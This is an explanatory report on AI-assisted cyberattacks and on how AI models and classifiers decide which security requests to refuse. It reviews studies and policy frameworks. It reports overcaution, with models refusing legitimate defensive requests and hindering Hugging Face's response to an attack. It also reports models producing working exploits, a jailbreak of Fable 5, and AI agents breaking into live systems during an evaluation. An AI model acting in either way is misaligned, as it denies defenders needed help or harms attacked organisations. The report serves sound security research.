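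Google believes this was the first cyberattack that AI ran from beginning to end with no person involved. Anthropic had made a similar claim about GTG-1002, but people still approved the important steps in that case. Code on a server is good evidence of what a system can do unattended, but weaker evidence of whether anyone was watching when it ran.

It is also unclear how much of the stolen data came from exploits that the system derived from patches. The same server held scripts for guessing passwords and for installing webshells, which are hidden programs that let an attacker control a web server. One script deleted webshells left by rival attackers, so the operator was evidently breaking into some servers that others had already broken into. Any of these methods could have produced some of the data. Matthews adds that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system broke into.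 exploit_agent belongs with new exploits for patched flaws, but nobody has published enough to show how much damage those exploits did.

The system used leading commercial models alongside locally hosted ones, which a developer can't control. Google saw other attackers use free, ready-made frameworks for AI hacking. One of them, CAIRN, was used in an intrusion campaign whose targets included the US aerospace sector, and someone used another to scan organisations across Asia for weaknesses.

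Hultquist summarised the November findings as showing that attackers still mostly target known, unfixed problems, but much faster and on a larger scale. That supports the people who worry most about old flaws, but it doesn't support the hope that recognisable wording will expose attackers, because exploit_agent starts from a code change.

Some AI-assisted attacks did not begin with a software flaw. SecurityBrief US describes a Google case in which the attacker entered a company's cloud account with an exposed access token, a kind of password for programs, and used the account to run AI models at the victim's expense. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports another case, in which attackers took over a cloud system and used AI agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours. A ban on finding new flaws or a list of dangerous CVEs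 would do little against attacks like these.

### BeyondTrust: a week from disclosure to CISA's catalogue

AI can also contribute to attacks indirectly, when researchers use it to find a flaw and report it responsibly, but attackers then exploit the flaw on unpatched systems. This happened in February 2026 with CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that let an attacker run commands on a company's server without logging in.

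Hacktron, a security company, found the flaw in late January using "AI-enabled variant analysis". Variant analysis starts from a known mistake and searches for similar ones, much as Google's Big Sleep did with SQLite. BeyondTrust confirmed the flaw on the day it received the report and had patched its cloud customers' systems two days later, on 2 February. On 6 February it published a warning and released a patch for customers who ran the software on their own machines. According to Rapid7, about 8,500 of these self-hosted systems were reachable from the internet and possibly vulnerable.

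Four days after the disclosure, somebody posted a proof of concept online. Intel 471, a threat-intelligence company, thinks that published technical analysis and the simplicity of the flaw made this easier. SecurityWeek's *BeyondTrust Vulnerability Targeted by Hackers Within 24 Hours of PoC Release* reports that the first attackers appeared within 24 hours of the proof of concept. On 11 February the security company GreyNoise reported a rise in scanning for the flaw, and two days later CISA added it to its catalogue and reported that exploitation was under way, according to Intel 471.

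The flaw went from unknown to patched on 6 February, and by about 10 February attackers were targeting it with reused exploits. AI's documented role was in finding the flaw. The attackers may have used AI too, but they hardly needed it because the flaw was simple and exploit code was public. Hacktron and BeyondTrust did almost everything that defenders ask for, and cloud customers were protected four days before the public learned of the flaw. Customers who had to install the patch themselves had about four days to do so before the attacks began.

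### PHP: a secret that lasted ten weeks

A larger and less clear-cut case involves PHP, a programming language that, by some estimates, runs more than 70% of all websites. In October 2026, its developers patched two flaws that, under the right conditions, let a stranger take control of a server. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that frontier AI had found the problem before attackers did.

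The order of events is probably right, but people had noticed part of the problem earlier. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a PHP developer saw the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024, while fixing another problem that an outside audit had found. The developers suspected the flaw was exploitable but could not show how. Every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking older software, and the security team could not agree on one. Work stopped and restarted for months.

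| Date | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A developer sees the first signs of one flaw | PHP's developers |
| 11 August 2026 | The security firm Calif and OpenAI separately report the cause, and Calif shows that it gives an attacker control | PHP's developers and a few companies |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempted attack | Possibly an outsider |
| 20 October | The CVE numbers and a video of Calif's exploit circulate online | Anyone following security news |
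| 21 October | One distributor publishes the fix early, then PHP releases it | Everyone |
| 19 November | SecurityWeek reports patches for seven more critical flaws | Everyone |

Calif was auditing PHP under a programme that gives open-source projects access to OpenAI's restricted security models. In August, AI-assisted auditing produced a practical route from a suspected weakness to control of a server, which gave a reason to stop arguing and fix the flaw. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, notes that Calif also credited an individual researcher with the discovery and the exploit.

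Calif and OpenAI reported the same underlying mistake on the same day, and the security company Wiz reported another way to attack it 13 days later. This is one example of different searchers finding the same flaw, though two of them were working within the same programme. If attackers with similar tools were also searching PHP, they had a fair chance of finding it during the ten weeks before the patch. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that the companies kept the flaws quiet because current models can produce exploits quickly.

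News of the vulnerability got out shortly before the official patch. Rumours spread, Calif published its video by mistake, and the software distributor Chainguard released packages containing the fix hours before it was generally available. The patch gap began during those hours, because an attacker could compare Chainguard's packages with the old version while most website owners had nothing to install.

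It is hard to say whether the PHP flaws were zero-days. PHP's developers had known of one since 2024, so for that flaw the answer depends on whether anyone attacked it before the fix. The attempt Amazon recorded came four days before the fix, but EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026) reports that Amazon could not tell whether it would have worked against a real system. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (2026) reports that several other security companies also saw attempts before the patches came out. CISA's rules count a failed attempt as exploitation, so a few ineffective probes could be enough for the flaws to be counted as zero-days in the statistics.

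Hundreds of purported exploits appeared within days of the patch. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. The PHP Foundation had checked several that circulated the evening before the release and found none that worked. These failures are a reason to be cautious about the laboratory results, in which the best models turned patches into exploits within hours. But the people posting code online may have had weaker models or less patience, or may only have wanted attention. Anyone with a working exploit also had good reason to keep it private.

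Greig and Arghire report attempts to exploit the flaws but no confirmed break-ins. Hundreds of websites went offline as a precaution, so a flaw can disrupt services even if nobody exploits it successfully. The danger also continued after the patch was released. An analysis that Greig cites found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them with versions too old to receive updates from the PHP project. Not all of these systems were necessarily vulnerable, but researchers at the network company Cisco estimated that about half of the vulnerable ones might never be patched. Arghire adds in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026) that the November patches had to correct an incomplete fix from October, so some owners who had updated promptly were less safe than they believed.

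### How far to trust the cases

The cases differ in how much anyone observed directly and how much investigators inferred.

| Case | Place among the four | What AI did, and the evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | New attack chain, mostly from known parts | Carried out most of the intrusion, according to Anthropic's own records |
| Criminal zero-day | Unknown flaw | Very likely wrote the exploit; possibly found the flaw |
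| APT45 | Reused exploits | Analysed CVEs and checked exploits, in prompts that Google observed |
| exploit_agent | New exploits for patched flaws | Wrote and ran exploits; nobody has said how many worked |
| BeyondTrust | Unknown flaw, then reused exploit | Helped researchers find the flaw; the attackers' use of AI is unknown |
| PHP | Partly known flaw, then attempts at new exploits | Helped researchers show the danger; probably wrote many of the failed exploits |

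The table includes all four kinds of case, so neither side can dismiss the other's examples as imaginary. But it doesn't show how common each kind is. Investigators found exploit_agent because its operator left a server open, and a more careful operator would not be in the table. Fully automated tools also leave many traces because they trade stealth for speed. A spy who used a model to find one flaw and then exploited it quietly by hand would give investigators little reason to suspect AI. The record therefore probably overstates the share of easily detected, automated attacks and understates the careful use of unknown flaws.

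Google Cloud warns that its zero-day figures cover only what Google tracks and may change as investigators discover older incidents. Counting zero-days developed with AI is harder because investigators also have to detect the model's role.

Writing style is becoming a poor guide to AI's role in an attack. Attackers can delete the explanatory notes from a script in seconds, and the method misses those who do. Hultquist now thinks it safe to assume that all attackers use AI in some way, and Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that they mostly use it as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting. If he is right, investigators now learn little from finding signs of AI in an attack. The important question is whether the attack would have failed, or taken much longer, without the model, and only the APT45 and GTG-1002 accounts include even a rough judgement on that.

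AI companies have better evidence than style because they can read conversations with their models, but they can't read conversations with other companies' models. Anthropic acknowledges that it sees only how Claude is used, but suggests that GTG-1002 probably reflects how attackers use other leading models too. That may be true, but one company's logs are not enough to establish it. Google concluded that the criminals probably had not used Gemini to create their zero-day exploit, but did not say which model they had used. If an attacker plans with one company's model and writes code with another's, neither company sees the whole operation. When the model runs on the attacker's own machine, the only complete log is there too, and investigators will see it only if the attacker is careless, as the operator of exploit_agent was.

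## Testing whether wording separates attackers from defenders

A model or filter has to classify a request during the conversation, often from its text alone, without the server logs and leftover scripts available to someone investigating an attack afterwards. Some requests are worded in a way that reveals an attacker, but others could come from anyone who works in security.

### The same request from either side

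Suppose two people give a chatbot the source code of the invented file-transfer server and ask it to check for common security mistakes. One is a programmer at the company that sells the server, and the other stole the code. Someone reading either request can infer that the sender has the code and wants to find its weaknesses, but not how the sender got it.

Linder and colleagues extend a request of this kind in stages. In one version the sender also asks for an exploit for each flaw, as a professional tester might. In the last version the sender asks the model to search the internet for targets and run the exploits against them. This version is much more revealing, because nobody has permission from the owners of every machine a search might find.

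Asking how a piece of malware survives a restart reveals less about the sender's intent. The sender has probably come across the malware or read about it, but may want to remove it or copy it. A follow-up question about how to delete the malware, or how to build the same feature into a program, might settle which. The original question also fits two opposite categories in Anthropic's rules for Fable 5, which classify malware analysis as benign but persistence, the technical name for surviving a restart, as high-risk.

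The two requests from Linder and colleagues differed only in their opening lines. Both asked the model to collect files that probably held passwords from a company's cloud storage and then erase the access records. The three models refused only the one with an openly malicious opening, but the task itself also suggested an attacker. The researchers' experts rated the request without considering its stated purpose and judged that legitimate users would seldom send it. An auditor might well look for exposed passwords, but has little reason to erase the records afterwards.

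In all three examples, the requested action is easier to identify than the sender's purpose. Experiments can test whether models respond to the action, the purpose or the vocabulary.

### Student defenders and three models

Campbell and colleagues published the best-known experiment on defenders in March 2026. They analysed 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every prompt therefore came from someone with a legitimate purpose. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all from 2024. A program searched each response for typical refusal phrases, such as statements that the model could not help.

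By this count the models refused 291 prompts, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The researchers listed 11 words associated with attacks, including "exploit", "payload", "shell" and "dump". The models refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained a listed word and 11.2% of the others.

The models refused 21.8% of prompts from students who said they had permission, for instance by mentioning the competition, compared with 11.6% of prompts from other students. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may signal that a request is sensitive, or may resemble the false claims that attackers make.

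Refusal rates also varied by task. They were 43.8% for system hardening (tightening a system's settings against attack), 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment and zero for log analysis.

The paper compared different prompts that students happened to write, some with listed words and some without, although its abstract calls them "semantically equivalent". A student who writes "payload" may be asking for something more dangerous than a student who doesn't. To show that the word itself caused the refusal, the researchers would have had to change only that word in the prompt.

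The researchers ran a similar test on the claims of permission. A model rewrote prompts to remove the claim, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They instructed the rewriting model to keep any attack vocabulary, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of the listed words. Even the result for permission is less conclusive than it looks, because the paper describes rewriting the prompts that the models had refused, and a model whose answers vary somewhat would accept a few of those on a second attempt even unchanged. Resubmitting the original prompts as well would have shown how much of the fall was due to chance.

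The highest refusal rate in the study, 50%, was for prompts that contained both a listed word and a claim of permission. The published rates imply only about ten such prompts. Five refusals out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 81%.

### Why the listed words predict so little

In the study, a listed word nearly triples the chance of refusal, yet the words are almost useless for predicting which prompts the models will refuse.

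Campbell and colleagues scored predictions of refusal by AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen refused prompt as more likely to be refused than a randomly chosen answered one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. A predictor that used only whether a prompt contained listed words or claims of permission scored 0.572.

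Another predictor used embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It scored 0.827.

The listed words do badly because they are rare. The paper doesn't report how many prompts contained them, but the number follows from the published rates. If *p* is the share of prompts with a listed word, then

0.305 × *p* + 0.112 × (1 − *p*) = 0.122

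which makes *p* about 5%. The whole numbers that fit best are 118 prompts with a listed word, of which the models refused 36. That is about one refusal in eight. The other 255 refusals concerned prompts that contained none of the words.

These derived counts also explain the low AUC. About 12% of refused prompts and 4% of answered ones contained a listed word. If we pair a random refused prompt with a random answered one, roughly 85% of the time either both contain a listed word or neither does, and the predictor does no better than chance. The words alone would give an AUC of about 0.54, and the claims of permission raise it to 0.572.

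The models refused prompts containing these 11 words more often, but "keyword-based refusal" is a poor description of how they decided. A filter that blocked only those words would have missed seven of every eight refusals. Campbell and colleagues first write that the models appear to match keywords, but later correct this and conclude that closeness in meaning to harmful material matters more.

That conclusion may also go too far, since embeddings reflect vocabulary as well as meaning. "Malware", "password" and "hack" are not on the list, and a list of several hundred words might have predicted refusals rather well. The AUC of 0.827 shows that refusals followed a pattern in the text of the prompts, but not whether that pattern was one of topic, vocabulary or requested action. The pattern was also not very tight, since the models had answered, on average, about two thirds of the ten prompts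 closest in meaning to a refused one.

### What counted as a refusal

The program that detected refusals made many mistakes. It counted a response as a refusal if it contained any phrase on a list that included "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A complete and useful answer about hardening a server would count as a refusal if it warned that an open port "could be used for" an attack.

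Three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand. The program had flagged 50% of them as refusals, the researchers judged that 35% were, and the two agreed in 80% of cases. It follows that 35 of the 100 flagged responses were not refusals, and that the program missed five refusals among the other 100.

Campbell and colleagues conclude that their rates are upper bounds, which doesn't quite follow. The program flagged only 12.2% of all responses but half of the sample, so the sample cannot be an ordinary random one. If it was chosen to contain equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses, the program's errors nearly cancel. About 65% of the flagged 12.2% and 5% of the remaining 87.8% would be real refusals, which is again roughly 12% of all responses.

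The overall rate may therefore be about right even though a third of the flagged responses were wrongly flagged. The comparisons between tasks are more doubtful. Answers about malware tend to mention malicious things, so wrongly flagged responses may be concentrated there, and the same could be true of hardening. In their summary for Scale Labs, the researchers also describe the 12.2% as outright refusals and say that vague answers are additional, whereas the paper's figure includes both.

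A larger limit is that no attacker wrote any of the prompts, so the study contains no evidence about missed attacks. A model that answered every request, including those from attackers, would have got a perfect score.

### Testing both errors at once

Researchers had already measured each error separately. XSTest and OR-Bench check whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, and Meta's CyberSecEval 2 (2024) reported a "false refusal rate" for security requests written for the test. Tests of the opposite error, complying with harmful requests, mostly used openly malicious ones, such as requests for malware. Neither kind of test covers the ambiguous requests in between.

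*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tried to cover them. It used 430 flaws, most of them published and a few from hacking contests, and made three requests about each. The first gave a model the source code and asked it to find and explain a flaw, much like the request about the file-transfer server. The second described the flaw and asked for a proof of concept, and the third asked for an exploit.

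The researchers treated every explanation as safe and every exploit as risky. Proofs of concept can be either, since one for a memory error may only crash a program, while one for a carelessly written web page may already run an attacker's commands on the server. Three security experts rated how much more work each proof of concept would need before it could be used in an attack. Based on these ratings, 157 were lower-risk and 273 were higher-risk.

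The test covered ten models. Seven were closed, meaning customers can use them only through the developer or its partners. The other three were open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them.

| Model | Lower-risk proofs of concept refused | Higher-risk proofs of concept refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 75.8% |
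| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.8% | 12.8% |
| GLM 5.3 (open-weight) | 0% | 0% |

The five models in the top row also refused every request for an exploit, so by the test's definition they missed no attacks, but they refused between 28% and 62% of the safe requests. Almost all the safe requests GPT-6 Astra refused were for lower-risk proofs of concept, since it refused only five of the 430 requests to explain a flaw. This matches OpenAI's stated policy. According to Campus Technology, the generally available version reviews and patches code but refuses to create proofs of concept.

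Opus 5.5 was much stricter. Its published rates imply that it refused nearly half of the requests to find and explain a flaw. Anthropic says every user may look for vulnerabilities in source code with two related models, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. If the same rule applies to Opus 5.5, most of these refusals were mistakes or part of the safety margin.

Saebo and colleagues combine the two errors by adding the share of safe requests that a model answers to the share of risky requests that it refuses, then subtracting one. A model that refuses everything or answers everything scores 0. A rule that looks only at what kind of help the sender wants, allowing all explanations and blocking everything else, would score 0.733. GPT-6 Astra came closest to that, with 0.724.

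The two remaining closed models were more selective in what they refused, but they were poor at separating harmless proofs of concept from dangerous ones. Opus 4.8 refused more of the harmless ones than of the dangerous ones. This may be because the harmless ones often involve memory errors, which sound like advanced exploit development, whereas a dangerous web flaw can need only a short, ordinary-looking request. The researchers did not test this explanation.

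Missed attacks were common outside the top row. On the risky requests whose results the researchers could check automatically, GPT-5.6 Terra produced a working result for 41.4% and Opus 4.8 for 21.6%. The open-weight models almost never refused and succeeded on 59 to 64%. In 12 cases, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra counted as having refused although a working proof of concept or exploit was already in its workspace, and a refusal that late prevents little.

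Separate filters, rather than the models' own training, produced 99.5% of the closed models' refusals. Campbell and colleagues looked for refusals in the words of the models' responses, and this difference is one reason not to apply the competition results to current models. The newer filters also don't have to work from words. SC Media reports that the safeguards on Fable 5 first examine the model's internal activity for signs of misuse and then apply a classifier.

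### Stated reasons and realistic targets

Saebo and colleagues also tested whether explaining a request changes how models respond. They added a short background to each request, such as a professional or educational reason, and ran five models on 50 of the tasks. Three models hardly changed. Opus 5.5 answered fewer of the safe requests, between 37.0% and 50.7% with a background compared with 53.4% without one. GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer of the risky requests.

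Together with the competition data, this suggests that a stated reason has no dependable effect. It probably shouldn't have much effect, because an attacker can easily write the same sentence as a defender.

*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) found both errors in the same models. The researchers tested eight models from late 2025 and early 2026 on tasks that involved breaking into websites. Some targets were bare demonstration pages that were obviously toys, though they carried the addresses of real sites. Others were realistic imitations of live government, healthcare, power and transport services, where the researchers think an agent should always refuse.

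Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all of the toy targets and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 85% of them, but neither refused any of the realistic targets. Six of the eight models refused at most 5% of the realistic tasks, and the strictest, GPT-5.2, refused 62%. Jones and colleagues wanted agents to examine a target before deciding and then refuse if it looked like a live service, which happened in 18 of 800 attempts.

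*Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) argues that safety training makes models rely on signs of risk in the text and neglect the likely consequences of an answer, which would lead to both errors. The agents' behaviour fits this general explanation, but results from eight models on one set of websites can't confirm it.

None of these tests shows how well models distinguish attackers from defenders, because researchers wrote the requests and decided in advance which ones a model should refuse. Saebo and colleagues, for example, count every exploit as risky, though professional testers write exploits for a living, and every explanation as safe, though an attacker may begin with one. Their results therefore show how well models distinguish kinds of help. Testing whether models can tell attackers from defenders would require a large set of real requests from people whose purposes are known.

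### When experts read the same exchange differently

Better filters may not solve the problem, because people who read the requests carefully also disagree. In CyberDualEval, three experts disagreed in 18% of pairwise comparisons about whether a proof of concept belonged in the lower-risk or higher-risk group, even though they worked from written guidelines and judged only the technical content.

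A more public disagreement followed the release of Fable 5 in June 2026. Amazon's researchers reported a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating the vulnerability. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended everyone's access to the model for more than two weeks.

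Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, saw a copy of the findings and thought the prompts were designed to support defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Anthropic came to a similar conclusion and found that every other model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more innocent requests during routine coding and debugging. Luta Security objected that such fixes slow defenders down. Both companies can be right about the facts, since they disagree about how many defenders it is acceptable to refuse in order to block one more technique.

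Refusals have already hindered a company during a real attack. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Saebo and colleagues report that leading models refused to help with critical parts of the defence, so Hugging Face turned to open-weight models it hosted itself.

### The case for markers

Given these results, one might conclude that developers should ignore markers altogether. That would be a mistake, because markers are cheap and sometimes informative.

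Searching a request for a few words takes almost no computing power and gives the same result every time. It may also inconvenience fewer defenders than expected. In the competition data, refusing every prompt that contained any of the 11 listed words would have blocked fewer than half as many prompts as the models did, though nobody knows how many attackers it would have caught.

Some markers also point to requests with hardly any defensive purpose. There are few innocent reasons to ask a general-purpose chatbot, using that word, to write new ransomware. But a filter also has to consider what the user wants to do, because a hospital technician who asks how to recover from ransomware uses the same word, and blocking that request would deny help during an emergency. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use even some of the techniques it wants to block outright in Fable 5, such as evading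 security software.

Markers should also catch careless people. The three models that Linder and colleagues tested refused the openly malicious version of their request, and the strictest models in CyberDualEval refused every openly worded request for an exploit. Real attackers are sometimes just as open, as APT45 apparently was in its thousands of prompts about CVEs. But security staff ask about CVEs too, and attackers are presumably a small minority of those who ask, so a CVE filter would probably stop mostly defenders.

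The value of this protection depends on what a careless person does after a refusal. Some will give up, but others will switch to an open-weight model or ask again without the word that triggered the refusal. The patch experiments showed that an attacker loses little by leaving out a flaw's name and number.

A missing marker is therefore weak evidence that a request is safe. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that, in agents, a reflex tuned to surface signs will miss dangerous actions that lack them. exploit_agent's comparisons of old and new code are examples of such actions.

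## Deciding which security requests to refuse

Developers have to write down what a model or classifier should refuse before they train it to do so, even if experts still disagree. They can base a rule on the topic of a request, the reason the sender gives, the technical help the sender wants, or the system that the help would affect.

### Four kinds of rule

A topic rule might ban everything about malware or exploits. It is quick to write, and it catches attackers who openly ask for ransomware. A more refined version refuses any request that matches an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, such as MITRE ATT&CK, which security professionals use to describe what intruders do.

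A match with a known attack technique is poor evidence of malice, because many of these techniques also have legitimate uses. Linder and colleagues compare a question about making a program start automatically when somebody logs in to a Windows computer with one about making a program start when a Cisco network device boots. The standard catalogues put both under the same technique. But administrators ask the Windows question fairly often, while the Cisco question is unusual, takes expert knowledge to answer and concerns a device on which intruders are harder to detect. A model that follows a topic rule has to answer both or refuse both. Defenders who are wrongly refused complain, so those mistakes are found quickly, but an attacker who gets an answer by avoiding the banned topic has no reason to report it.

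A rule based on stated intent catches people who announce a crime, but honest people can't prove what they say. In an example from Jones and colleagues, someone who claims to be a Wikipedia security engineer asks Anthropic's Claude Code to test the login page on a trial version of the site. Claude Code refuses because it can't check the claim. This rightly stops a liar, but it would also wrongly stop a real engineer who needs the page tested before launch. A letter of authorisation would hardly help, since anyone can forge one. Developers can find this rule's failures without waiting for an attack by sending the same request with different reasons and seeing whether the answer changes.

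A content rule is based only on the technical help requested, not on the user's reason. Attackers therefore gain nothing by lying about their purpose, and everyone who makes the same request gets the same answer. The rule most hurts professionals who attack systems for a living, such as penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own networks. Even testers with a signed contract are refused the same help as criminals. The rule also fails to stop attackers who divide their work into small, acceptable requests, as the GTG-1002 group did. No single conversation looks wrong, so the developer may notice the attack only after reviewing the account's activity as a whole.

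A target rule bases refusals on whose system is at risk. It suits agents, which act on systems directly, better than chatbots, which may have no information about where their advice is used. It can protect a hospital from strangers, but it also blocks the hospital's own security staff. It fails when an attacker reaches a protected system through an unprotected one, and the developer may learn of such an attack only from news reports.

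### Five ratings for each request

Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at Irregular, developed a content rule with more than one dimension. They were dissatisfied with earlier tests, which label requests safe or unsafe without explaining why, and with the models trained this way. For instance, three leading models refused to help collect posts from a website that tries to block bots, but agreed to gather a company's password files and erase the access records.

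Their framework rates each request on five scales.

| Dimension | What it measures | Lowest rating | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer completes | Almost none | Full or near-full automation |
| Offensive risk | How much harm the attack could do | Negligible | Critical to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer contains | Non-expert | Ten or more years' experience |
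| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Negligible | Essential |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users send such requests | Extremely rare | Extremely common |

Contribution and complexity together indicate how much the answer raises an attacker's chance of success. Complexity matters because an attacker gains little from help with something a beginner could do alone. Multiplying the increase in the chance of success by the harm of the attack gives a rough estimate of the attacker's gain. Benefit and frequency indicate what defenders would lose from a refusal. Complexity also affects that loss, because an answer that contains expert knowledge lets less experienced staff do work they otherwise couldn't.

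To build the framework, security experts wrote requests that they considered benign, dual-use or malicious. They rated the requests on a provisional set of dimensions, ignoring any stated purpose. Then they looked for counterexamples, which were pairs of requests with identical ratings that a reasonable policy might still treat differently. A counterexample meant that a dimension was missing or badly defined, so they revised the set and repeated the process until they could find no obvious counterexamples. The ratings therefore organise expert judgement, and Linder and colleagues do not present them as an objective measurement.

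The framework leaves developers to choose a policy for which requests to refuse, and the published examples show how much depends on that choice. Under the strictest policy, a model answers only when the offensive risk is low and the defensive benefit is at least moderate. It would refuse someone who wants a safer configuration for a company's DNS, the system that directs visitors and email to the right servers. The experts thought the answer would contribute almost nothing to an attack and would significantly improve security. But they have to rate the risk as if an attacker had asked, and an attack on a company's DNS could do moderate harm, so the risk does not count as low. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that this policy would block many useful requests.

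Under another example policy, the frequency rating alone can determine whether the model refuses. The model answers a request with a meaningful contribution, medium risk and significant defensive benefit if such requests are "quite common" among honest users, but refuses if they are "quite uncommon". The experts' ratings are most subjective for frequency, because each expert goes by the organisations where they have worked. Linder and colleagues recommend using collected data to rate frequency instead.

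They admit other limits. They rated the requests by hand, whereas a real system would have to do it automatically, perhaps after training on experts' ratings. Experts sometimes disagreed, for example about whether a certain way of extracting passwords takes one to three years' experience or three to ten. The framework judges each request alone, without the conversation or the user's history. It gives the same ratings to advice about an action as to an agent performing it, although a developer might want to allow only the advice.

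A more basic gap is that the framework leaves out the number of attackers. It counts the benefit to all honest users together but the harm of only one answer. Suppose 1,000 people send the same request in a month. Refusing makes much more sense if 500 are attackers than if 5 are, but the framework's five ratings are the same in both cases. Linder and colleagues suggest adding the frequency of illegitimate use in future, but outside experts would struggle to estimate it because the evidence is in the developers' private records.

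### One request in four steps

The staged request about a private codebase starts more innocently than the earlier versions, with the sender asking only about syntax errors and unused imports (borrowed code that the program loads but never needs). The table shows how four simple rules would handle the request as it grows. The topic rule bans vulnerabilities and exploits, the content rule refuses anything that makes at least a "meaningful" contribution to an attack, and the target rule protects critical services.

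| What the sender asks for | Contribution to an attack | Topic | Stated intent | Content | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax errors and unused imports | Almost none | Answer | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Common security flaws | Minimal | Refuse | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Flaws, and an exploit for each | Meaningful | Refuse | Answer | Refuse | Answer |
| Flaws, exploits, and attacks on targets found online | Full or near-full | Refuse | Answer | Refuse | Depends on the targets |

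The topic rule blocks the search for flaws, which the programmer at the file-transfer company needs. The intent rule blocks nothing, because the sender gives no reason for the requests. If the sender had opened with a threat, it would have blocked even the syntax check. The target rule can't be applied until the last step, and even then an agent has to search for targets before it can tell whether any of them is a hospital.

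Which requests the content rule refuses depends on how strictly the developer sets it. A more permissive developer could allow exploits and refuse only the automated attack, which would please penetration testers. Linder and colleagues publish only the contribution rating for these four requests, so a policy that used all five dimensions might refuse different ones.

The request can also start from a patch. Someone could ask a model to explain what a Firefox patch changed, then to identify the flaw it fixed, write an exploit, and attack computers that lack the patch. The codebase probably contains unknown flaws and the patch reveals a known one, but a content rule would stop both senders when they ask for the exploit. A developer using this rule doesn't have to decide in advance whether old or new flaws are more dangerous. A ban on requests that name a CVE would miss both senders, and a ban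 on searching for unknown flaws would miss the one with the patch.

### Refusing by protected sector

In June 2026, Jones and colleagues proposed a target rule under which agents would refuse without exception only where an unauthorised test could do the most damage. They proposed this because they think agents cannot reliably check whether somebody has permission to test a system. Security professionals could not use agents that refused to touch any live system, but anyone could misuse agents that believed every claim of permission.

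It sorts targets by colour. Red targets belong to government, healthcare, the power grid or transport, and an agent should always refuse to attack them. Green targets are obvious practice systems, such as the deliberately broken websites used in hacking contests, and an agent should always help. All other targets are yellow, and whether to help depends on context. Before deciding, the agent should inspect the target, for instance its page content and the certificate that identifies its owner, rather than rely on the address in the request.

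Such a rule works only if an agent recognises a protected system and acts accordingly. In one part of the study, eight models had to plan a security assessment of real public websites without attacking them. The researchers later showed the models their first view of each site again, and seven of the eight judged it to be a live system at least 60% of the time. Yet the strictest model had refused only 13% of these tasks, and six had refused none. This is a mild test because planning is less dangerous than attacking, but it suggests that recognising the target is not the main difficulty.

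The four sectors are a sensible list of places where a successful attack could kill people, but Jones and colleagues do not consider it complete. They also note that most cybersecurity work falls into the yellow category, for which the current rule gives little guidance. They tested only website flaws, while the more important systems in these sectors are usually internal and can't be reached by outsiders for testing.

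Past attacks show that rating the immediate target can also miss the eventual victims. The makers of NotPetya began with the company behind an accounting program, and the SolarWinds attackers began with the maker of a network management program. An agent that examined either company would have found an ordinary software business and rated it yellow, although the eventual SolarWinds victims included nine federal agencies. WannaCry spread to any vulnerable machine it could reach, including machines in hospitals, so its makers never had to name a hospital as a target.

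The same problem makes the rule work poorly for research into unknown flaws. FreeBSD and PHP don't belong to any one sector, because hospitals, banks and hobbyists all run them, so searching their code for a flaw doesn't reveal whom someone might attack with it. A rule based on targets can stop an agent from using an exploit on a power company, but only after someone already has the exploit.

### Fable 5's four classes

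Anthropic combines several of these rules in the classifiers for Claude Fable 5, which sort security requests into four classes. Anthropic described these classes after it restored access to the model in July 2026.

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, moving stolen data out of a network | Block all |
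| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, penetration testing, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted people |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, questions about historical vulnerabilities | Allow |

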